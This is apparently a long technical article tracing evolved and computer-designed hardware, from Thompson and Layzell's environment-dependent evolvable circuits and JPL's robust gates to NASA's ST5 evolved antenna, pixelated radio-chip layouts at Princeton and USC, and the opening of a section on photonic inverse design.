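Some circuits in earlier experiments worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Layzell confirmed this by adding an equivalent resistance to a simulation, which made the simulated circuit work.

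Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and filtering. Reloading a stopped circuit made it work again, whether the iron was on or off. But it failed if the computer set the switches in a different order, so it probably depended on electric charge left behind by the original sequence.

A search on real hardware can therefore use anything that affects the score during the test, including the measuring instruments, the room and what happened just before. The ten real oscillators show that it does not always do so, but a wiring diagram may not fully describe the result. Reproducing the radio's score in another building would require the wiring, the circuit board and a similar source of radio waves.

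Bird and Layzell considered the radio a success of a different kind, because the search had produced a sensor nobody had specified. They knew of only one earlier device like it. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask grew fine threads of iron by passing current between electrodes in a solution of ferrous sulfate. He rewarded useful behavior with more current, and in about half a day the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Bird and Layzell argue that no search in simulation could have produced such a sensor.

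The radio is easier to explain than the circuits that worked as Layzell intended. Probing a typical oscillator showed that it did not derive its slow oscillation from two faster ones. Replacing its transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 percent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance Layzell expected did not oscillate. The switches almost certainly matter, but nobody could measure what was happening inside them.

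### Evolving over an operating envelope

Engineers can make a circuit less dependent on one set of conditions by testing every candidate on several chips and at several temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that works in only one combination will then score badly.

Temperature is hard to vary. Layzell considered heating and cooling the hardware while testing each candidate, but large changes take far longer than a one-second test, and rapid ones would damage the chip's packaging. Using only components that tolerate heat would not be enough, since Thompson's temperature-sensitive circuit ran on a chip rated for the normal commercial temperature range. Layzell thought the only practical method was to keep several chips at different temperatures and test every candidate on all of them.

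Thompson was already taking this approach. Whitley and colleagues describe his apparatus, which he called the Evolvatron, as a controlled environment that exposed candidates to a range of conditions during the search.

The search must then combine the individual results into one score. Averaging them can hide a failure, since a circuit that works perfectly on four chips and fails completely on a fifth still scores 80 percent. Scoring each candidate by its worst result would prevent this, but nearly every candidate might score zero early in the search.

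The envelope also covers only the conditions someone thought to vary. Testing circuits on ten chips at ten temperatures on Layzell's bench might still have produced a radio, because the same PCs would have been running in every test.

### The work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wanted evolved circuits that they could manufacture. Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues reviewed their own designs and other people's in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (2004), and found that evolved circuits normally fail outside the narrow conditions in which they evolved. Circuits evolved in simulation sometimes failed on a chip, and circuits evolved on a chip sometimes failed in simulation.

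JPL's answer, mixtrinsic evolution, was to test circuits both in simulation and on hardware. The program can score each candidate both ways, or alternate between the two over the generations. A circuit that exploits an error in the simulator then does badly on the chip, and one that exploits a peculiarity of the chip does badly in the simulator. This should also eliminate radios, as long as the simulation leaves out the PCs' signals.

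The team found that their tests had left out requirements that a human designer would take for granted:

- **Speed:** An evolved NAND gate, which should output 0 only when both inputs are 1, worked when its inputs changed every few microseconds but gave wrong answers over several seconds. Some circuits of this kind worked only if the inputs changed before stored charge could leak away.
- **Order:** An OR gate responded well to the one sequence of inputs used during the search, but very slowly to some changes that the sequence had left out.
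- **Load:** An AND gate's output weakened when it had to drive a copy of itself, as gates in real circuits do.

The team applied these lessons to evolve a gate that switches between NAND and NOR logic when its supply voltage changes between 1.8 and 3.3 volts. No conventional design for such a gate was available. The search typically used 40 candidates and 400 generations, all in simulation. The tests covered every input change that should alter the output, and each ran long enough to catch circuits that relied on temporary charge.

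JPL then had the gate manufactured, and measurements on the chip agreed closely with the simulation. Stoica and colleagues describe it as the first fabricated chip to validate a circuit whose layout of connections came from evolution. The search used only normal temperature and voltage, but the design also passed later checks with the supply voltage 10 percent above and below normal, and at −20 °C and 200 °C. Most, but not all, of the team's other circuits passed similar checks.

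The same engineers also tried to restore circuits that had failed. In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) evolved circuits on a reconfigurable chip at room temperature, heated the chip until the circuits stopped working properly, and then ran the search again while the chip was hot. The motivation was missions to places such as Venus, where the surface is hotter than 460 °C.

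A new search recovered a rectifier, which passes half of each wave, at 280 °C. Another recovered an amplifier at 245 °C, although part of that circuit was a conventional human design. The third circuit was a filter meant to pass a 1 kHz tone and weaken a 10 kHz one, and its recovery at 230 °C was only partial:

| | Gain at 1 kHz | Change in gain from 1 to 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Original circuit at room temperature | 3 dB | −14 dB |
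| Original circuit at 230 °C | −12 dB | −4 dB |
| New circuit evolved at 230 °C | 1 dB | −7 dB |

The new filter passed the low tone almost as well as before, but was much worse at separating it from the high one.

A search on this system could take as little as 20 seconds, so evolving a new circuit for each temperature may be easier than finding one that works at all of them. But the processor running the search stayed at room temperature, and on Venus it would be as hot as the circuit. Above 280 °C the chip's switches stopped responding to their control voltage, which made further recovery impossible. Keymeulen and colleagues also caution that failure rates and lifetime, which they did not measure, are the real limits on practical use.

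### The same sensitivity on modern chips

Whitley and colleagues showed that the original problem remains on newer hardware. They evolved their oscillator on one iCE40 chip at room temperature, so the search did not select for robustness. On the only other chip where it ran, it oscillated at about 30 kHz, far from the target frequency.

Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the evolved circuit's frequency by several orders of magnitude, until the output dropped to 0 volts. The circuit recovered when the chip cooled. After the chip was refrigerated at 7 °C, the circuit took several minutes to start working, by which time the chip had warmed up again.

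The winning oscillator also pulsed irregularly at room temperature. It held a high voltage with unevenly spaced dips, and its measured frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz. The score depended on the number of pulses in one second, so unevenly spaced pulses counted as much as regular ones.

### What robustness costs

Three chips, three temperatures and three supply voltages make 27 combinations. Testing Thompson's candidates under one set of conditions took about 14.5 days, so testing them under all 27 in succession would take more than a year. Testing in parallel would avoid the delay but require 27 test stations. Searching under normal conditions and checking only the finished designs, as JPL did with its NAND/NOR gate, requires less testing, but some of them will fail.

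Restrictions can also save time. JPL's engineers allowed a logic circuit's inputs to connect only to the control terminals of transistors, which draw very little current. The restriction made it easier for one circuit to drive another and cut the search time almost tenfold.

But a search over many chips can no longer exploit an effect that differs from one chip to the next, and such effects helped make the early circuits so compact. Human designers face a similar trade-off. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common transistor whose gain ranges from 200 to 800. If an engineer knows the gain of a particular BC109, an amplifier built around it needs only two external resistors, but the amplifier will fail with a different BC109. A design that works with any BC109 needs about four times as many external components.

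Bird and Layzell accept that constraining the search can make circuits easier to understand, but warn that it may also remove the advantages of unconventional design. Stoica and colleagues suggest that circuits suited to manufacture may also be easier to explain.

Whitley and colleagues argue that ignoring the imperfections of individual chips is wasteful. They cite a project that used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust clock timing on chips after manufacture, correcting signals that arrived out of step. Each adjustment has to work only on the chip it was evolved for, so the search must be repeated for every chip.

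## The evolved antenna on NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites

In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, which tested new equipment and measured Earth's magnetic field. Each satellite had two antennas. A contractor had designed one, a helix, by conventional methods. The other was a single wire bent at odd angles, and an evolutionary algorithm had chosen the bends.

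Unlike the searches at Sussex, this one scored its candidates in a simulator, so engineers understood the physics of the finished antenna from the start, but they did not know the reason for each bend.

### What the antenna had to do

NASA first planned an elongated orbit reaching about 35,000 kilometers above Earth. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list the main requirements for that orbit:

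| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transmit frequency | 8,470 MHz |
| Receive frequency | 7,209.125 MHz |
| Gain from 40° to 80° off the antenna's axis, all the way around | at least 0 dBic |
| Standing wave ratio | below 1.2 transmitting, below 1.5 receiving |
| Height and diameter | below 15.24 cm each |
| Mass | below 165 g |

Both frequencies are in the X-band, a range of microwaves that spacecraft often use. Their wavelengths are about 4 centimeters. The antenna needed a wide bandwidth because the two frequencies are about 16 percent apart, and a wire that works well at one wavelength usually works less well at another.

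Gain is the strength of an antenna's signal in a given direction relative to that of an imaginary antenna that spreads the same power evenly in all directions. The two signals are equal at 0 dBic, and each additional 3 decibels doubles the antenna's signal. The "c" stands for circular polarization, in which the wave's electric field rotates as the wave travels, like the thread of a screw. If the field stayed in one plane, the signal could fade and recover as the satellite spun. The beam also had to be wide because the required directions covered about 30 percent of a sphere.

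The standing wave ratio measures how much power bounces back from the antenna into the cable. A ratio of 1 means none does, 1.2 means slightly under 1 percent, and 1.5 means 4 percent.

The mission also issued a "desired" pattern with a gain of 2 dBic at 80° from the axis and 4 dBic at 90°. The contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, designed its helix largely for this pattern, while the NASA team worked toward the requirements in the table.

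### Two ways to encode a wire

The team decided in advance that the antenna would have four identical arms around a central feed wire, each turned 90° from the next. The search produced one arm, and the program copied it three times. The team tried two ways of encoding the arm.

The first did not allow branches. It listed the three coordinates of each point where the wire ended or bent, so an arm with four straight segments took 12 numbers.

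The second encoding described an arm as a small program, similar to those in Logo, a teaching language in which users steer a "turtle" that draws lines. One command added a straight piece of wire of a given length and thickness. Three others rotated the drawing direction around the x, y or z axis. The commands formed a tree, and the wire branched wherever the tree did.

The best branching antenna, ST5-3-10, came from a surprisingly long program. Two rotations are enough to point a wire in any direction, but this program sometimes used up to a dozen in a row. An engineer reading it would not learn much about why the wire turns where it does.

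### Scoring the candidates

A program called the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, version 4, simulated every candidate. Such programs divide the wires into short pieces and solve a system of linear equations for the current in each piece. They then add the waves from all the pieces to find the gain in any direction. Each piece affects the current in all the others, so moving one bend changes the current throughout the antenna.

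The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, and simulating all of it would have been too slow. The program therefore treated its top as an endless sheet of metal. The team later reanalyzed promising designs on a sheet with the size and shape of the satellite's actual top.

For the branching antennas, the search tried to minimize

F = V × G × O

V is the product of the standing wave ratios at the two frequencies, with extra penalties for high values. For example, a receiving ratio of 1.5 counted as 2.0. Ratios below 1.1 counted as 1.1, so reducing them further did not change V.

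G and O depended on the gain in about 800 directions, spaced at 5° intervals from 40° to 90° off the axis. G was 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall below 0.5 dBic. O was 1 plus a tenth of the number of directions with a gain below 0.01 dBic. An antenna with a gain of −0.5 dBic in 20 directions and at least 0.5 dBic in the rest would have G = 3 and O = 3, so its score would be nine times as bad as if it had no weak directions. The requirement was 0 dBic, and the team added half a decibel to allow for errors in the simulation.

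The search for antennas without branches used a simpler score that left out the standing wave ratio. It squared every shortfall in gain below 3 dBic and summed the squares over both frequencies.

Nobody can bend a wire exactly as drawn, so the program simulated each branching candidate several times with small random changes to its angles and thickness, and kept the worst score. Even among poor antennas, this score differed between better and worse designs, so the search could make progress from the start. The antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

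According to a NASA announcement carried by SpaceNews, the software examined millions of designs and took about 10 hours on a network of 120 personal computers to produce the first antenna.

### A new orbit and a new antenna

The mission was supposed to share a rocket with a larger payload, but no suitable launch became available. Carlisle, Webb and Slavin (2004), in *Space Technology 5*, report that in March 2004 NASA approved a new plan to launch the satellites alone on a small Pegasus XL rocket, into a polar orbit between 300 and 4,500 kilometers high. By then the first evolved antenna was already in flight-qualification testing.

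In the lower orbit, the antenna also had to cover the directions from 0° to 40° off its axis, with a gain of at least −5 dBic. That is only about a third of the signal from an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions, but the four-arm design could not meet the requirement. As Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain, it had a null, a direction with no signal, exactly on its axis.

The reason is symmetry. A four-arm antenna looks the same after half a turn, so the field on its axis must also stay the same. But the field there points sideways, so half a turn reverses it. Only a field of zero is unchanged when reversed, so the field on the axis must be zero. No choice of bends could change this, and running the old search longer would not have helped.

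The team switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, because they had found branching antennas hard to build precisely. They then changed the score to give each angle its own target, minimum and weight. At 60° off the axis on the transmit frequency, the target was 2 dBic and the minimum 0 dBic. A gain of 1 dBic there added 3 penalty points, and a gain of −1 dBic added 15. On the axis, a gain of −1 dBic added only 2 points. Because the satellite would spin at about 40 turns a minute, the team replaced O with a measure of how much the gain varied around the antenna.

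Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) report in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* that they evolved two new antennas and built prototypes within a month of the change. NASA chose one of them, ST5-33-142-7, for the flight.

*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA technical brief, attributes this speed to "minimal changes" in the algorithms. Those changes may have been small, but they included replacing the four-arm form, a decision made by engineers who understood why that form could not work.

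### Comparison with the contractor's antenna

The first evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the contractor's helix. SpaceNews reports that NASA scientists had spent two years developing the software, and the three person-months presumably don't include most of that work.

The redesign has no direct comparison, because the helix flew with the beam shape the contractor had developed for the original orbit, and nobody timed a redesign by hand. The four weeks are also calendar time, while the five months are labor time.

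Unlike the helix, the evolved antenna needed no circuits to match it to the cable or to feed its wires out of step with one another, which saved two steps in design and construction.

Linden and colleagues also measured pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite:

| Antennas on the satellite | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two helices | 38% |
| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

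The satellites flew with the mixed pair. The published plots from these tests show an evolved antenna called ST5-104.33, so the percentages may not describe the exact shape that flew.

In a 2004 competition entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that their antenna met the mission requirements and the contractor's helix did not. This was true of the requirements in the table, but they left out that mission managers had accepted the helix because its pattern was closer to the "desired" one. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) gives a fairer summary, calling the original evolved antennas comparable in performance to the helix.

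### What engineers could and could not explain

Anyone with the simulator could calculate the current at every point on the wire and the signal in every direction. The team could also explain the features it had imposed. The antenna has one arm because four identical arms leave a null on the axis, and no branches because branches are hard to build.

They could also partly explain what the bends do together. Circular polarization requires currents in two perpendicular directions, a quarter of a cycle out of step. The helix's feeding circuit helped produce this delay. The evolved antenna has no such circuit, so the delay must come from the shape of the wire.

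Nobody could say why each bend in the antenna has the angle it does. *NASA's Evolved Antenna (2004)* says the strange shape is to be expected because "most human antenna designers would never think of such a design". That explains why no engineer drew it, but not why any one bend is there. There may be no reason except that this combination of bends scored well.

### Testing and flight

The team tested its antennas at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves so that reflections do not distort the measurements. The original four-arm antenna met the gain requirements, but its standing wave ratio was slightly too high. Lohn and colleagues attributed this to the test equipment and predicted that proper matching would lower the ratio. Linden and colleagues report that the chamber test confirmed that the redesigned antenna met the new requirements.

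The antenna also had to survive the launch and work in space. Carlisle and Webb report in *Space Technology 5* that every component went through a full qualification and acceptance program before installation. Engineers then tested the assembled satellites for vibration, shock, extreme temperatures in a vacuum, and electromagnetic interference. They also checked each component's magnetism, because the satellites carried sensitive magnetometers.

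These tests could establish a good deal about the antenna without an explanation of its design. It has no moving parts and its response does not depend on earlier signals, so engineers can measure it at the frequencies and in the directions that matter. It is also much less sensitive to temperature than Thompson's circuit. A copper wire lengthens by less than 0.2 percent when it warms by 100 °C, which would shift the antenna's best frequency by about the same proportion.

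It also helped that NASA was flying Space Technology 5 to test new technology, and that each satellite had a conventional antenna on its opposite side.

The satellites launched on March 22, 2006, carrying the first evolved hardware in space, and operated until June 30. Carlisle and Webb write that the evolved antennas "performed very well" and were in use throughout the mission. NASA's *Enabling Technologies* reports that they operated well within specification. Neither source gives measurements of the antennas' radiation pattern in orbit, but their brief assessments are good evidence that the antennas worked for the three months.

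### Later evolved antennas

The same group next worked on NASA's TDRS-C, a planned satellite for relaying signals from other spacecraft. It needed an array of 46 small S-band antennas, operating at about 2 GHz. The specification called for two types, one that only received and one that also transmitted. *Evolutionary Design of a Phased Array Antenna Element*, by Globus, Linden and Lohn, describes a single evolved design that met the requirements for both.

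This time the engineers chose a more familiar form, a row of metal crosses along a central line, and the search set only their sizes and spacing. The team did about 150 evolutionary runs, followed by two rounds of small random improvements, with a limit of 25 million simulations in total. Of the 23 designs in the last round, most came very close to the specification and one exceeded it. The team analyzed the best design with a second, more accurate simulator, adjusted it slightly and built it. Laboratory measurements largely agreed with the simulation. When Linden and colleagues wrote about the antenna, NASA had not yet decided whether to use it or a human design.

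Evolved antennas flew again in 2013. Kuroda, Allard and colleagues (2014) confirm in *Comm for Small Sats* that all three radio antennas on LADEE, a NASA spacecraft that studied the Moon's thin atmosphere, came from this process. They add that engineers developed an S-band version for IRIS, another NASA spacecraft launched in 2013.

LADEE depended on its evolved antennas much more than Space Technology 5 had, because it had no conventional ones. Its engineers identified the new antennas as a risk before launch and accepted that risk. Tests early in the flight showed that the real gain patterns were slightly shifted from the modeled ones. The shift caused no significant trouble because the radio link had ample margin. Some of that margin came from using larger ground dishes than planned. Engineers had designed the link for 18-meter dishes, but the mission mostly used 34-meter ones, which collect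 about three and a half times as much signal.

In *Automated Synthesis of a Lunar Satellite Antenna System*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2015) report that the antennas they designed provided 65 percent more downlink coverage than the conventional antennas NASA had considered, and a cost saving of 44 percent.

The practice continued after its first mission, but by 2014 it does not seem to have spread far beyond the people who started it. Jason Lohn and Derek Linden worked on all of these projects except possibly IRIS. Lohn had moved to Carnegie Mellon University, which was developing the method commercially with a company called X-5 Systems. One colleague, Bruce Blevins, had been on the other side of the original comparison, at the contractor's laboratory in 2003. He later co-authored the papers on the redesigned antenna and on LADEE.

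## Radio chips whose designers cannot say why the layouts work

A radio-frequency integrated circuit, or RFIC, is a chip that sends or receives radio signals. Phones, car radars and satellites contain them. A transmitter uses a power amplifier to strengthen the signal before it reaches the antenna. A receiver uses a low-noise amplifier to strengthen the faint incoming signal and filters to remove unwanted frequencies.

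Groups at Princeton University and the University of Southern California have used computer searches to design the metal layouts on radio chips. The layouts look like QR codes, and members of both groups have said they cannot explain them.

### Why a piece of metal acts as a component

Any strip of metal has a little inductance, which opposes changes in the current. A strip 0.1 millimeters long on a chip might have 0.03 nanohenries. At 1 MHz, this adds about 0.0002 ohms of impedance, which an engineer can ignore. But the impedance grows in proportion to frequency, and at 60 GHz it is about 11 ohms. Two strips side by side also form a capacitor that matters only at high frequencies.

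The length of the metal also matters. A 60 GHz wave is 5 millimeters long in air and about half that in the glass-like insulation of a chip. A metal strip a quarter of a wavelength long that branches off a signal path and is unconnected at its far end acts like a short circuit to ground at that frequency. At millimeter-wave frequencies like this one, the shape of the metal therefore largely determines what the circuit does.

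Engineers call the parts without transistors passives. One common passive is a matching network. An antenna usually has an impedance of 50 ohms, while the transistors in a power amplifier may work best when driving a much lower one. The matching network converts one to the other, and without it much of the power would reflect back.

Engineers describe a passive component by its scattering parameters. S₂₁ is the ratio of the wave leaving the output to the wave entering the input, and S₁₁ is the ratio of the wave reflected at the input to the wave entering it. Both change with frequency. In a device that loses no energy, |S₁₁|² + |S₂₁|² = 1, because all the power either gets through or comes back.

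### Designing from templates

*Algorithmic Design and Optimization of On-Chip Multilayered Pixelated Passive Networks* (Chenna and Hashemi, 2025) describes how engineers normally design a passive network. They start from a known arrangement, such as a spiral inductor with a capacitor on each side, and adjust its dimensions. They have to simulate the whole layout after each change, because neighboring pieces of metal affect one another. If no dimensions meet the specification, they try a different arrangement. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the Princeton group, calls wireless chips "fundamentally handcrafted" in Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*.

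A computer can also design from templates. In *TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026), a language model used standard chip-design software to design most of a 240–251 GHz transmitter. A radio engineer would recognize its Colpitts oscillator, frequency doubler and bowtie antenna. The QR-code layouts are hard to read because the search could put metal anywhere, not simply because a computer designed them.

### The Princeton method

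*Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu et al., 2024) presents a method that produces passive components in minutes and designs them together with their amplifiers. The program divides an area into a grid of square pixels, each either metal or empty. A neural network predicts the scattering parameters of any pattern, and an evolutionary algorithm uses these predictions to compare candidates.

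A filter from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden shows the steps on a larger scale, with pixels 0.9 millimeters wide on a circuit board. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 random patterns on a 13 × 13 grid, then rotated and mirrored them to get 400,000 training examples. Training a neural network on these examples took eight hours on one graphics card. The network then predicted the scattering parameters at 19 frequencies from 1 to 10 GHz, with an average error of 3.2 percent on patterns it had not trained on.

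The finished filter closely matched its simulation. It lost less than 0.36 decibels, or about 8 percent of the power, at frequencies up to 7 GHz, and let through less than 1 percent of the power above 9.5 GHz.

Even this small grid allows 2^169 patterns (about 7 × 10^50), so the training examples cover almost none of them. This matters because similar patterns can behave differently. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a single pixel to one layout substantially changes its S₂₁. A surrogate can easily fail to predict such a change, so the chosen pattern still needs a full electromagnetic simulation before manufacture.

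The adjoint method would avoid a neural network, but it requires the simulator's internal matrices, which users of commercial chip-design software generally cannot access. *Multiport Analytical Pixel Electromagnetic Simulator (MAPES)* (2025) describes a program that instead evaluates each new pattern using a precomputed table of impedances for the grid, without a neural network or a new full simulation. On a desktop computer, the program took 10 to 38 minutes to optimize filters on a 16 × 16 grid, and its predictions agreed well with measurements.

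### From specification to finished chip

The 2024 method still needed people to choose much of the surrounding circuit. In *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025), the Princeton group added reinforcement learning, which selects the circuit's arrangement and component values. The pixel method then fills in the metal between the components, producing a layout file ready for a chip factory.

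More recently the group has used diffusion models, neural networks that start with random noise and remove it in steps to produce a layout. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026), a summary of an article by Sengupta, reports that the model produces a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes. That presumably excludes training time.

A diffusion model can also produce a layout that resembles its training examples but does not meet the specification. Saha and colleagues, at Oregon State and Yale, therefore run a real simulator during generation. Their program develops a batch of layouts in parallel, and at a few late steps it simulates all of them and shifts each one by

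ρ K (y − z), where K = C_xz (C_zz + σ²I)⁻¹

Here y is the desired response, z is the simulated response of that layout, and ρ sets the size of the correction. C_xz measures how the layouts and their responses vary together, and C_zz measures how the responses vary among themselves. The constant σ² sets how closely the response has to match y. If the layout and the response were each a single number, K would be roughly the slope of a line fitted through the batch. The program uses only the simulator's outputs to estimate which changes will help, while the adjoint method makes a similar estimate from the simulator's internal matrices.

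The Princeton group has had its chips manufactured and measured. In *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs*, Zhou, Karahan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated power amplifiers between 30 and 120 GHz. According to AInauten News' *AI Is Designing Radio Chips That Humans Couldn’t Even Imagine*, a 2023 amplifier covered 30 to 100 GHz and reportedly set records for bandwidth, output power and efficiency. Toohey reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on all three measures. These comparisons come from Sengupta's own article.

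*Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) gives more detailed efficiency figures for an amplifier from Chalmers, which works at lower frequencies and uses gallium nitride transistors instead of silicon ones. A pixelated network combines the transistors' outputs. Between 1.9 and 2.5 GHz, the amplifier converted 51 to 63 percent of its supply power into radio power at full output, and 48 to 54 percent at a quarter of that output.

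### The USC method

Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at USC use several layers of metal instead of one. Vertical connections called vias can join adjacent layers, but only where both layers have metal. With three metal layers and two via layers, each grid position has 13 possible arrangements.

More layers also make simulation slower. In one comparison, a multilayer layout took 10 to 20 times as long as a single-layer layout of the same area. Chenna and Hashemi therefore decided against training a neural network. Chenna estimates in Gruet (2026), *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, that generating the training data would take several decades. Chenna must be assuming larger layouts or many more examples than the Chalmers filter needed, because at the speed of the USC simulations described below, 100,000 layouts would take about three months.

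Their search uses a full simulation to score every candidate. One of their designs was a power combiner, which joins the outputs of two amplifiers. The objective was to maximize

the smallest value of |S₂₁| at any frequency from 20 to 120 GHz

The search began with a plain piece of metal joining all the terminals. In each round, the program made six copies of the best layout so far, flipped up to nine random pixels in each, and simulated them. It kept the best copy if that improved the score and otherwise tried again. A round took about eight minutes, and a finished design took 6 to 10 hours and 250 to 500 simulations. The grid had 11 rows and 15 columns, but the left half had to mirror the right, so the search had 88 positions to fill. That still allows 13^88, or about 10^98, layouts.

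Chenna and Hashemi also left the ground connections to the search. Engineers put a solid sheet of grounded metal under some components and avoid it under others, and no consistent rule covers both cases. In simulation, the resulting combiners had lower losses, wider bandwidth and a smaller area than the earlier designs they were compared with.

The current version of the program handles up to seven metal layers, and Gruet reports that a single component can have 10^324 possible layouts. Tower Semiconductor has manufactured the group's chips with standard processes. Gruet says the power amplifiers are over 30 percent efficient at millimeter-wave frequencies, on chips smaller than a grain of rice. *Inverse Design of Multilayered Pixelated mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* reports that the search laid out the whole core of each amplifier, including the transistors, in a few days.

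The measured filters were less impressive. Chenna and Hashemi say that they performed about as well as many published filters but did not beat some of the best conventional ones. The researchers had not tried to maximize performance, but their objective function also omitted S₁₁. It rewarded only a high S₂₁ at the wanted frequencies, on the assumption that a filter with little loss and good transmission cannot reflect much of the signal. Some of the manufactured filters lost more energy than expected, so the assumption failed and they reflected too much.

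### What the designers cannot explain

Chenna told Gruet, "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work." Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, said he often asks himself why the computer's designs are better than his own, but for now he can't say. Sengupta said of the Princeton chips, "Humans cannot really understand them," in a Live Science interview quoted by Futurism.

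The physics behind these layouts is known. The simulators solve Maxwell's equations, the standard laws of electricity and magnetism. Chenna and Hashemi report that measurements of their chips closely followed the simulations. If the layouts relied on an effect missing from the simulations, the two should have disagreed. Thompson's tone detector, by contrast, never worked in simulation.

The designers lack an account of what each part of the layout does. In a pixelated filter, the same piece of metal may carry the signal, store charge and couple to its neighbors, so it is hard to say which pixels to change to move the filter's upper frequency limit.

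Hashemi's question is slightly different, because a person could understand how a circuit works and still not know why it beats the alternatives. The search probably did better partly because it could use several layers of metal in any pattern, while an engineer working from templates considers only a few familiar shapes. But this does not explain why one particular pattern performs so well.

The layouts may also be harder to read than they need to be. As in optics, many layouts can have nearly the same response, and Saha and colleagues would like the search to find ones that people can interpret. The USC filters began as 14 standard filters made of inductors and capacitors, which the search gradually made unrecognizable.

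Researchers can recover some of a layout's structure after the design is finished. When the Chalmers team scanned the electric field above their filter, they found patterns resembling coupled lines and stubs, both textbook components. A language model also drew up equivalent circuits for Princeton's layouts, which suggests that some of their structure can be recovered too. Designers may therefore come to understand some layouts that they could not explain when they finished the chip.

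### Errors and manufacturing tolerances

The searches also produce designs that don't work well enough. Zhou and Sengupta collected seven of Princeton's evolved layouts that had missed their specifications, and they note that engineers have no established way to find out why such layouts fail. The same is true if a chip's performance shifts after manufacture. The language model suggested small changes to the seven layouts, and five then met the specification in full simulations. The other two improved but still failed.

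People also have to step in during a search. Chenna and Hashemi's filter objective had separate weights for passing the wanted frequencies and blocking the others. They adjusted these weights by hand while the program ran, to keep it from producing filters with an undesirable response.

Random pixel patterns often contain two squares that touch only at a corner. Chip factories don't allow this, and it can also cause problems in the simulator. Chenna and Hashemi extend one of the squares slightly so that the two overlap, and they include the extension in every simulation.

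They argue that their chips tolerate manufacturing errors about as well as conventional ones. The pixels are 6.5 to 10 micrometers wide, while errors in metal width are typically tens of nanometers, so an error of 50 nanometers would change a pixel's width by less than 1 percent. Inverse-designed optical devices have much finer features, so the same error affects them far more. Layer thickness also varies, but engineers can simulate that with the usual tools.

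This is a reasonable argument, and the agreement between simulation and measurement supports it. Saha and colleagues' single-pixel example is less worrying than it may seem, because a factory is unlikely to add or remove a whole pixel by accident. But they also warn that small changes in geometry can have large effects in sharply tuned circuits, and a design that relies on precise cancellation could be sensitive even to small errors. Nobody has measured how often that happens. Chenna and Hashemi say a statistical study would need either thousands of manufactured chips or a specially written simulator.

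### Unreadable layouts as protection

Chenna and Hashemi also suggest that layouts nobody can read could help trace counterfeit chips, which can end up in medical devices or military equipment. A search that relies on chance produces a different layout each time, so a company could give every customer a chip that performs the same but looks different. If a copy appeared on the market, the company could tell whose version had leaked.

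To test the idea, they ran the same search twice from the same starting layout. The two filters looked different, but their measured losses and bandwidths were nearly identical. They then made further versions by shrinking the pixels in small steps and using the search to restore performance after each step. In about three days, this reduced the pixel width from 10 to 6.5 micrometers and the pattern's area by more than half, without degrading the filter's performance.

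The unreadable layout is supposed to stop a thief from disguising a copy. A thief who understood a conventional filter could rearrange it and keep it working, but one who doesn't know what the pixels do would probably break the circuit by changing them. In *Algorithmic Design of Nonintuitive On-Chip Multilayered Passive Networks*, the USC researchers call this obfuscating the hardware.

The disguise would give limited protection, because a thief can copy a layout exactly without understanding it, and anyone with the chip can connect instruments to it and measure what the filter does. Disguising a layout may not be very difficult either. Chenna and Hashemi changed the appearance of their own filter, without understanding it, by running a search from the existing layout. A thief with a simulator and a few days of computing time could do the same. Tracing leaks is probably the stronger part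 of the proposal, as long as the thief copies the chip unchanged.

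## Photonic devices and metamaterials computed from the desired behavior

Light and radio waves obey the same equations, so engineers can compute an optical component much as they compute the metal on a radio chip. Some complete optical devices, though, are smaller than a single pixel on the USC radio chips.

A photonic chip carries information as light instead of electric current. The light travels along waveguides, often strips of silicon about half a micrometer wide surrounded by glass or air. It stays inside because silicon's refractive index, the factor by which a material slows light, is about 3.5, much higher than that of air or glass (about 1.45).

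A demultiplexer, also called a wavelength splitter, sorts light by wavelength, and it combines the wavelengths when light runs the other way. Piggott, Lu and colleagues (2015) report in *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact and broadband on-chip wavelength demultiplexer* that conventional splitters are tens to hundreds of micrometers across, and that someone designing an optical component by hand usually has only two to six dimensions to adjust.

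### Computing a wavelength splitter

Suppose a small square on a chip must send light of 1,300 nanometers to one exit and light of 1,550 nanometers to another. Each point in the square may be silicon or glass. The program divides the square into cells and gives each a number β, which is 0 for glass and 1 for silicon. During the search β can take any value in between. Wang, Makarenko and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design*, give the usual rule for such a mixture:

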